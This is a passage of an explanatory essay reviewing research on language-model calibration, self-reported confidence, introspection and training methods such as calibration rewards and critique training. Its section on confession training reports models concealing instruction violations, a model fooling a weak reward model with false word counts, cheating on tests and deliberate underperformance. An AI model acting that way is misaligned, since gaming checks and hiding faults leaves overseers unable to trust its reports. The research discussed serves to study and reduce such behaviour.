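In one test, they took the activations at that line break from a question where Gemma had low confidence and put them into a question where it had high confidence. Gemma's confidence rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping activations between two high-confidence questions had much less effect. In another test, they blocked the position that produces the rating from reading the question and answer. About 10 percent of ratings changed, no more than in a control test. Blocking that position from reading the line break changed about 21 percent.

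The stored assessment contained information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38 percent. That favours a second-order account, but the additional information did not make the ratings more accurate. Their AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability of the answer.

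If models usually produce ratings this way, asking "How confident are you?" mostly retrieves an assessment the model has already made, rather than prompting it to re-examine the answer. However, the main experiments prevented the model from reasoning in writing before it gave the rating. Asking for a counterexample makes the model produce new text that it can take into account, which could change its assessment in a way that asking only for a number would not.

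### Whether models act on their confidence

A confidence figure would be mere decoration if it had no connection with what the model did. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured their confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They described the choice with a logistic formula, which in its simplest form is:

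probability of abstaining = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence))

If a were 3 and b were −6, for example, the model would abstain 77 percent of the time at 30 percent confidence, half the time at 50 percent confidence and 23 percent of the time at 70 percent confidence. The formula therefore recovers a model's unstated threshold. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject matter did.

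The researchers also changed Gemma's activations directly, a technique called steering. They took the average activations on questions where the model was confident, subtracted the average on questions where it was not, and added the difference to its activations on new questions. This made the model abstain less often, and subtracting the difference made it abstain more often. But they had defined "confident" partly by how little probability the model gave to abstaining, so the difference may have reflected a preference for answering as well as confidence in the answer.

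Verbal confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. But it was worse than token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so the additional information it carries may be about something other than correctness.

### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. A model answered a question and, in a separate step, stated its confidence. Kumaran told the model only later that it could either commit to the answer, which would go to an imaginary user, or abstain and say "I don't know". Kumaran could then check how well that confidence predicted both the model's choice and whether the answer was right.

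Four models answered without written reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. They abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Their confidence ratings, on a scale of ten verbal categories, had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65 for correctness, depending on the model and question set. Calibrated token probabilities did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. But the ratings predicted whether a model would later abstain better than they predicted correctness, with a median gap of 0.13, compared with 0.02 for token probabilities.

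The gap alone does not show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below 60 percent. Its confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even if it predicts correctness poorly.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. If answers with a token probability of 70 percent usually get a stated confidence of 80 percent, and one of them gets 95 percent, its remainder is +15 points. Kumaran also removed the part of token probability that stated confidence could account for. The table gives the median AUROC of each remainder.

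| Remainder | Predicting the later choice | Predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without what token probability explains | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probability, without what stated confidence explains | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The remaining part of stated confidence still predicts whether the model will commit, but it predicts correctness no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate signal of readiness to commit, because if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither outcome.

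That last step is open to question, because the noise could affect the choice as well as the rating. A model might overestimate the chance that an answer is correct because the topic is familiar, then both rate the answer highly and commit to it for that reason. The error would then predict the choice but not correctness, as in the table. The results are therefore consistent with either a readiness to commit or a poor estimate of correctness that the model acts on. Either way, the part of stated confidence that goes beyond the token probability gives users little information about whether the answer is correct.

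Gemma's activations showed the same imbalance. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's activations just after it had answered, before it had been told about the choice. The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether it would later commit, but only 0.66 for predicting whether it was right. At the end of the question, before Gemma had answered, the AUROC for predicting the choice was 0.68, so most of the signal appeared once there was an answer to evaluate.

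Kumaran then used steering to check whether this signal affects the choice to abstain. The steering direction was the difference between answers with high and low stated confidence, minus whatever it shared with token probability. Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already rarely abstained. Since the ratings came before any mention of abstaining, this experiment avoids much of the problem with the earlier steering experiment. Kumaran ran it only on Gemma 4, because the two kinds of confidence overlapped too much to separate in Gemma 3.

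In four reasoning models, stated confidence again predicted the model's choice better than it predicted correctness, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. But token probability lost its advantage as a guide to correctness, with stated confidence doing better in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. Written reasoning inflates the token probability of the answer it leads to, so asking these models how confident they are may be the better of two imperfect methods.

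### Games instead of self-reports

An animal can't describe its confidence, so researchers check whether it declines the tests it is likely to fail. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this idea to LLMs in two games.

In the Delegate Game, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen. A model that could predict which questions it would get wrong could pass those on, and the team could then score higher than either member alone. Of the models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this with its teammate, beating the better member's score by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

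Most recent models showed some self-knowledge. They were more likely to keep questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test, even after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and question length. But the correlation never exceeded 0.3. Models also relied on misleading signs. Several passed on more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

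In the Second Chance Game, a model was told that its previous answer to a question was wrong and had to choose a different one. It could not see the previous answer, so it had to work out what it would have said. For comparison, Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which models were told only that the response had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but even the best achieved only about half the possible increase. For some of them, more random answering could explain the result. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 passed every check meant to rule out such explanations on both sets of questions.

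The games avoid the problem of models repeating human descriptions of self-doubt, and still show evidence of some self-knowledge. They also suggest that a model must both have a confidence signal and use it over other cues. Some models tended not to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record.

### Noticing an implanted thought

A more ambitious claim is that models can observe their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for this. The model's description must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not infer it from what it has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own, not merely produce a word that the state makes likely. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for this last condition.

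Lindsey tested the claim by implanting concepts in a Claude model's activations. For "dust", he recorded the activations when someone asked the model about dust and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the resulting pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection and identified the concept before otherwise mentioning the word. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time with the best settings, and it never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Adding the same patterns did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions.

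In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply. When asked, the model usually said the word was an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. This explanation was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word, but it was not wholly invented, because it depended on the model's earlier internal state.

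The wording of the request also matters. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reported only 0.3 percent of injections by default. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9 percent. False reports rose by just 0.6 percentage points, so the document did more than make the model agreeable. Signs of detection were present inside the model before it read the document but faded in its final layers, so a model's denial is weak evidence that it has nothing to report.

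Singh and colleagues accept that some models can detect injections, but question what those models are detecting. Lindsey's trials were either normal or altered, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd, without identifying its activations as the source. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept, and left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When given a choice between an altered prompt, altered activations and neither, they failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, because researchers outside Anthropic have no access to its activations.

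They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input text, in its raw numerical form, predicted many of the labels as well as the models did. When they made the labels arbitrary, so that the meaning of the text gave no clue, Llama 3.1 8B did little better than always guessing the most common label. A model could therefore succeed in the original task without examining its own activations.

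The general-alarm explanation is incomplete because Claude sometimes named the concept, which a model that detected only that something was odd could not do. Singh and colleagues cite work by Lederman and Mahowald suggesting that models detect an anomaly without being able to identify it. The Qwen model could partly identify the concepts. After it had read the document, its reports about nine possible concepts carried 1.05 bits of information, compared with the roughly 3.2 bits needed to identify all nine perfectly.

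Much of this dispute matters less for calibration than for the nature of machine minds. Singh and colleagues point out that a program could reliably report altered activations by checking whether a single number exceeded a threshold, and nobody would call that introspection. But an equally simple check that mostly flagged wrong answers would be very useful. Calibration requires a report that depends on the right internal signal, and the commitment experiments give more reason than the introspection experiments to doubt that models' reports do.

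### Matching the wording to the uncertainty

Most people who use a chatbot never ask for a percentage. They judge its confidence from phrases such as "it is" and "it may be". Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether this wording matches a model's internal uncertainty, which they measured by sampling 20 further replies and checking how many supported each claim. Another model rated how decisively the original reply stated the claim. For a reply with N claims:

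faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose a reply states a name with a decisiveness of 1 and a date with a decisiveness of 0.7, and the samples support them at rates of 0.9 and 0.4. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2, so faithfulness is 1 minus 0.2, or 0.8. The overall score averages evenly over levels of internal confidence, so a model can't score well just because the questions were easy. A model that always sounded certain would therefore score 0.5. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54.

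Asking models to express uncertainty helped somewhat. The researchers then added prompts that described the model as having a good sense of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging. To see which part mattered, they also tried the examples alone. The ranges in the table come from prompts written by two models.

| Model | Asked to express uncertainty | With examples of hedging | With examples and the description |
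|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The examples alone produced half to three-quarters of the improvement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing models how to hedge, and less from telling them that they know themselves well. Accuracy stayed about the same, and human judges preferred the new replies to those from the simple request 83 percent of the time.

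The scores are less impressive than they look, because a model could reach 0.75 by hedging every claim to the same middling degree. Its decisiveness would always be 0.5, which is 0.25 away from internal confidence on average. A model can therefore score well as a linguistic version of the constant predictor, while a user still can't tell which claims to check. With the simpler prompts, decisiveness and internal confidence were only weakly correlated. The better scores under the new prompts would be more convincing if that correlation had risen too.

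Faithful wording can still be inaccurate. A model that repeats the same misconception in all 20 samples is faithful when it states it firmly. Liu and colleagues found only weak to moderate links between faithfulness and ordinary calibration, and some methods designed to improve calibration made the wording much less faithful.

### Calibrated but not candid

The opposite failure occurs when a model's internal confidence is accurate but its wording hides it. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that is 70 percent confident on each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it begins every reply with "The answer is", so users who believe every answer are misled 15 times. DeVilling argues that such a model is not humble, because humility requires speakers to assert no more than their evidence supports.

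The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which the speaker cares about making an impression and not about the truth. DeVilling argues that post-training produces the same indifference in language models by rewarding replies that please people. He supports this with examples and earlier studies but no new experiment, and whether better rewards can fix the problem is a separate question.

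The argument works against calibration that stays hidden inside the model, but it has less force when the model tells the user its confidence. DeVilling contrasts a forecaster whose 60 percent predictions of rain come true 60 percent of the time with one who says "It might rain" when unsure, and calls only the second humble. But a forecaster who announces "60 percent" is just as candid and gives people more information to plan with.

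A model that words its answers candidly is not humble unless it is also willing to revise them. It could say "I'm not certain" whenever appropriate and still ignore good evidence against its answer. And if its sense of certainty mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, a candid report of that sense could still mislead the user about whether the answer is right.

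## Training with scored feedback, in people and in models

Poorly calibrated people can improve with scored feedback. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, asked people for 200 probabilities in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had similar results. The training helped modestly on several related tasks but not at all on two others.

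Such quick learning suggests that people mainly learned how far to adjust their stated confidence, not which answers to doubt. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that feedback on people's performance reduced their overconfidence, but that improving their discrimination took feedback about the subject matter.

The feedback also has to include the score. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. People's calibration improved when they were told how well calibrated they were, and the improvement came in a single step between the second and third sessions. Telling them only the outcomes made very little difference, perhaps because few people tally their own results.

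### Weather forecasters and tournaments

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, in *Calibration of Probabilities*, describe weather forecasters as "quite well calibrated", while most other groups they reviewed were overconfident. Forecasters give a probability of rain every day and soon learn whether it rained. They also have expertise and good data, so feedback may not be the only reason for their good calibration.

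In the 2010s, the US intelligence community sponsored the largest test of scored forecasting, a series of tournaments in which five university teams competed to put probabilities on world events. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and scored their forecasts with the Brier score, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Each year it put the top 2 percent, whom it called superforecasters, on separate teams.

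In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) credit better forecasts to training, teamwork and grouping top performers together. The training taught people about common biases and encouraged them to start from how often similar events had happened. *Developing expert political judgment* reports that less than an hour of this training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent over a control group across four years. That would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18 or 0.19.

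Mellers (2015) found in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years running, although people who rank at the top partly through luck should do worse the next year. Their record is weaker evidence for feedback than it may seem, because the project selected them for their skill and then let them work together. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) also credit the formula that combined the individual forecasts. The control group received scores too, so the 6 to 11 percent measures what instruction added to scoring.

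### What next-token training rewards

Pretraining scores a language model on every token it predicts. The penalty is the log loss, −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 50 percent, and 4.61 if it gave 1 percent.

Suppose 30 percent of the texts that discuss a subject repeat a myth and 70 percent give the correct account. If a model gives the myth a probability of q, its expected loss is:

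expected loss = −0.3 × ln q − 0.7 × ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.3/q + 0.7/(1 − q), which is zero only when q is 0.3.

| Probability given to the myth | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.64 |

The same holds for any number of possible continuations. If p is the true share of each continuation and q the model's probability for it, the expected loss splits into two parts:

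−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first part depends only on the texts, so the model cannot change it. The second part is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every continuation. Log loss is therefore a proper score, like the Brier score, and pretraining rewards calibration.

But this is calibration about text, so the best predictor gives the myth 30 percent whether it is true or false. A model that gave the myth almost no probability because it is false would incur a heavy penalty whenever a text repeated it. Calibration about text becomes calibration about facts only where writers tend to be right, as when an answer key follows an exam question.

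The confidence a model states in words can also be miscalibrated because the model learned from people's writing. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that most people are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, and a perfect imitator of their writing would be too. If people who write "I'm 99 percent sure" are right 80 percent of the time, a good text predictor learns to write "99 percent" where they would.

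### Calibrated falsehoods

A model can be perfectly calibrated about text and still state falsehoods. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it should give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, so any date it produces will almost certainly be wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues from similar reasoning that good text predictors can be expected to produce falsehoods even under ideal conditions.

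Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to question-answering models that can say "I don't know". If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many other facts the text leaves out. The result applies to arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from a pattern.

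Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The variation between the answers showed that the model was uncertain, although it gave each date without saying so.

### When calibration extends to meanings

Next-token training scores exact wording, but a user wants to know whether "Paris" is right, however the model phrases it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains why calibration might extend from words to meanings. Suppose that when 70 percent of a model's sampled answers to a question agree, the majority answer is right only 60 percent of the time. The model could then reduce its log loss by lowering the probability of every wording of that answer. Pretraining should find this improvement if it is easy to learn.

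To make the adjustment, though, the model has to adjust its first token, so it must be able to predict the answer it is about to give. This is easy for a question about the capital of France but hard for a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve it. They assume that pretraining finds the easy improvements, and support this assumption with experiments and weaker proofs.

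More than 650 tests covered models from four families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each test measured confidence by the agreement among 50 sampled answers per question. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered immediately, in a word or a sentence. Small base models did about as well as large ones.

Written reasoning disrupted calibration on mathematics problems and made base models underconfident. If 60 percent of the samples reach the right answer on nearly every question, the confidence is only 60 percent, but the majority answer is almost always right. A user could therefore do well by trusting the majority answer and ignoring the percentage.

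### What post-training changes

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 includes an early comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but after reinforcement learning they no longer did.

A small example shows why rewarding correct answers can have this effect. Suppose answer A has a 60 percent chance of being right and answer B has a 40 percent chance. If a model answers A with probability q, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. Always answering A makes the model right 60 percent of the time, while answering A at the calibrated rate of 60 percent makes it right only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training on this reward therefore pushes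 the model to answer A every time, so its samples agree completely even though it should still be only 60 percent confident.

Post-training does not always worsen calibration, because some of it still uses log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The two trained only with log loss, the base model and a version trained to imitate example conversations, were better calibrated than the version trained further on preferences between pairs of replies. Preference training can also encourage sycophancy.

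### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give "I don't know" partial credit, but perhaps less than it would give a fair answer containing a falsehood. A developer who wants a model to rank highly on these tests has a reason to train it to guess.

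They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions to each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The average score from answering is above zero exactly when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80 percent likely to be right would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70 percent likely to be right would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

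| Threshold | Cost of a mistake | Model should answer if its chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | anything above zero |
| 50% | 1 | above 50% |
| 75% | 3 | above 75% |
| 90% | 9 | above 90% |

Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. The threshold needs to be stated because it determines when a model should answer and when it should abstain. A model that abstains whenever it is less than 75 percent sure is too cautious for a quiz but not cautious enough for prescribing medicine. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to state these thresholds because they expect developers to pay less attention to separate tests of honesty.

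The proposal changes what the tests reward, but it cannot by itself give a model a good estimate of p. A model that is 95 percent sure of everything would answer every question at every threshold in the table and lose heavily at the highest ones.

### Paying for the right confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the estimate itself into the reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, has the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is:

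reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is:

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The model therefore does best by stating a confidence of p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose it can choose between answer A, with a 60 percent chance of being right, answer B, with a 30 percent chance, and an answer that is certain to be wrong.

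| Answer and stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| A, 60% | 0.36 |
| A, 100% | 0.20 |
| B, 30% | 0.09 |
| Certainly wrong, 0% | 0 |

If the reward measured calibration alone, with no point for a right answer, the best the model could expect from A would be −0.24, while an absurd answer with zero confidence would score a perfect 0. Log loss would also favor a deliberate mistake, even with the point for a right answer, because the expected reward for A would be 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1, as the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also explains.

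The formula weakens the incentive to get better at hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 10 to 20 percent adds 0.10 to the ordinary reward but only 0.03 to the formula's reward. Raising it from 80 to 90 percent adds 0.17 to the formula's reward.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also tested it on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and mathematics. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

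| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

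After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was useless. A model that is right 63 percent of the time and always claims to be certain has a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The calibration reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also made stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which lowering every confidence score by the same amount could not have done.

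The first row is consistent with a difference between the confidence implied by a model's sampled answers and the confidence it states. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models from the same Qwen family were well calibrated when confidence was measured by counting sampled answers, yet the stated confidence of the model in this row was off by 53 points on average. The two teams used different questions, but pretraining does not train a model to make its stated confidence match its own samples.

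As with Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers, much of the benefit did not transfer. The calibration error on the six other sets was seven times as large as on questions like those in training, though about half what it was after pretraining alone. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's confidence in its different answers to the same question often added up to more than 100 percent.

### Telling a model to analyse its uncertainty

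The same study compares training with questioning. Damani and colleagues gave the conventionally trained model the prompt to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. They also tested the calibration-trained model without that analysis. The table gives the calibration error on the familiar questions, with the other six sets in brackets.

| Training | No analysis | With analysis |
|---|---|---|
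| Reward for right answers | 0.37 (0.46) | 0.34 (0.39) |
| Calibration reward | 0.09 (0.26) | 0.03 (0.21) |

Asking for an analysis helped both models, but it removed less than a tenth of the conventionally trained model's error on familiar questions, while training removed most of it. Earlier experiments suggested that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer. The calibration reward encourages the model to base its stated confidence on correctness instead.

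*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by using the confidence a model states during its reasoning, as well as the confidence it gives for its final answer. This could matter for long problems, where a reader may want to know which step is doubtful.

### Learning from graded answers

Models can also learn from scores without reinforcement learning. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues took models such as LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B, now several generations old, graded their answers and trained them to predict the grades. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked better than prompting and nearly as well as training on 20,000. The predictions also remained reliable on subjects rare in the training data.

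A model could learn to predict its grades in two ways. Kapoor and colleagues compare them to guessing when a friend is making mistakes in foreign languages. You could keep a list of the languages she is bad at, or learn the languages and listen to what she says. To tell these apart, they kept the questions and grades but swapped the answers for wrong ones, so that the model could only learn which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong. It still did surprisingly well, but much worse than with the real answers, so it had learned something about whether an answer fits a question.

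A model that scores better after training with scored feedback may have learned more about which answers are right without becoming more aware of its own state. Mistral 7B, for example, predicted LLaMA-2 7B's mistakes better than LLaMA-2 7B predicted its own. Developers could therefore use one strong model to check many others.

### Training on written criticism

Learners can tell from a grade that an answer is wrong, but not what should have made them doubt it. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on written critiques. They had a model answer 2,000 questions and state its confidence in each answer. GPT-4o, given the correct solution, then wrote a critique of that confidence, and the researchers trained the first model to produce the critique itself. In one example, the model answers "no" with 50 percent confidence when the correct answer is yes. The critique cites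 the wrong conclusion and the doubts the model expressed, and suggests about 20 percent.

For comparison, they told some models to criticise their own answers without any training, and trained others on confidence figures alone, 80 percent for a right answer and 20 percent for a wrong one. The table gives the calibration error for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of the same size that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

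| Model and questions | Asked for confidence | Told to criticise itself | Trained on figures | Trained on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, single facts | 0.195 | 0.238 | 0.193 | 0.194 |
| Qwen, several facts combined | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.588 |
| Reasoning model, single facts | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Reasoning model, several facts combined | 0.261 | 0.278 | 0.235 | 0.176 |
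| Reasoning model, mathematics | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.467 | 0.432 |

Self-criticism made calibration worse in all six rows, though sometimes only slightly. Critiques from a teacher helped on questions that took several steps to answer, but had no effect on questions about single facts, which involve little reasoning to criticise. On questions that combine facts, training on figures alone achieved about 70 percent of Qwen's improvement but only about 30 percent of the reasoning model's, so the words sometimes mattered more than the figures.

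Critiques also transferred better. When Zong and colleagues trained Qwen on the questions that combine facts and tested it on mathematics, its error was 0.571 with critiques and 0.625 with the figures. Both errors are very large. The reasoning model's AUROC on mathematics rose only from 0.27 to 0.33, so it remained more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

### Training models to confess

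OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a related kind of training, aimed at misconduct more than uncertainty. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a prompt and was then instructed to report what the answer should have done, whether it had done so, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault could not reduce the reward for the original answer.

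In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it 4.4 percent of the time on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model had misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, it would have concealed or overlooked 22 percent of its faults.

In one experiment, a weak reward model judged whether sentences had the required number of words. The model being trained learned to fool it by writing that number after each sentence, whatever the true count. The same reward model also judged the trained model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the trained model admitted nearly every failure.

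Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty was the easier way to earn the reward. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of fooling the tests does better by cheating. Once it has cheated, it can easily show how, and the judge can easily check. They add that the judge doesn't need to know the right answer, so developers could use confession training on ordinary tasks. They found that after training, the model was much more likely to say outright in its confessions that it had failed. It seemed to get worse in one test, in which models deliberately underperform, mostly because it admitted its wrong answers without giving the reason.

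A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that the argument covers only admissions. If a model reports that nothing is wrong, checking the report is as hard as checking the original answer.

That objection bears directly on calibration. According to OpenAI, almost all the faults the model failed to confess came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Confession training therefore works best on faults the model can already detect. The model has usually not detected a confident factual error, and rewarding candour gives it no new evidence about the fact.

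Later work has tried to keep the training from changing the main model and has tested how far to trust confessions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the model answers, so training the reporter cannot change the answers. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) examined 14 models with implanted quirks and found that confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A comparison model with no implanted quirk also gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession whose details depended largely on the question, so a leading question can evidently draw a false confession from a model as well as from a person.

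### Whether questioning can supply the training material

Even if a question in a single conversation does little for calibration, Socratic questioning may still be useful as a source of training material. Developers can question models to get objections, analyses of uncertainty and reports of the models' faults, then train on the ones that prove accurate. Socrates thought the slave boy would need to be asked the same questions many times, which is closer to training than to a single conversation.

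The experiments give this reply some support. Analysing uncertainty improved calibration even after training with the calibration reward, and teachers' critiques transferred better than figures alone. But in both cases an answer key was used to identify the wrong answers. When Zong and colleagues removed the key and had models criticise themselves, calibration got worse. Questions can direct a model's attention to a weak step, but the model needs graded answers to learn how often such a step leads to a wrong answer.

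Training a model on written doubts can also reduce its accuracy. Before applying the calibration reward to mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained one version of their model on analyses of uncertainty that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 500 solutions. On other subjects, this version was the best calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.18, compared with 0.25 without the extra step. But its accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9 to 43.8 percent, possibly because the extra training erased some of what it had learned earlier.

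None of these studies isolates the effect of questioning. Damani and colleagues tested a version of their model without the analysis, but that version had still produced the analysis throughout training. A fairer comparison would train two copies with the same grades and the same amount of writing, and have only one of them look for reasons against its answers. If that copy then discriminated better on new subjects, some of the improvement could be attributed to the questions.

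There are also no grades for many of the questions on which people most need humility. The tournaments used only questions that events would settle, and the model experiments used trivia, science and mathematics questions with known answers. It is hard even to measure whether a model trained this way would express suitable doubt about a moral dispute or a contested historical claim, because there is no agreed answer to score its confidence against.
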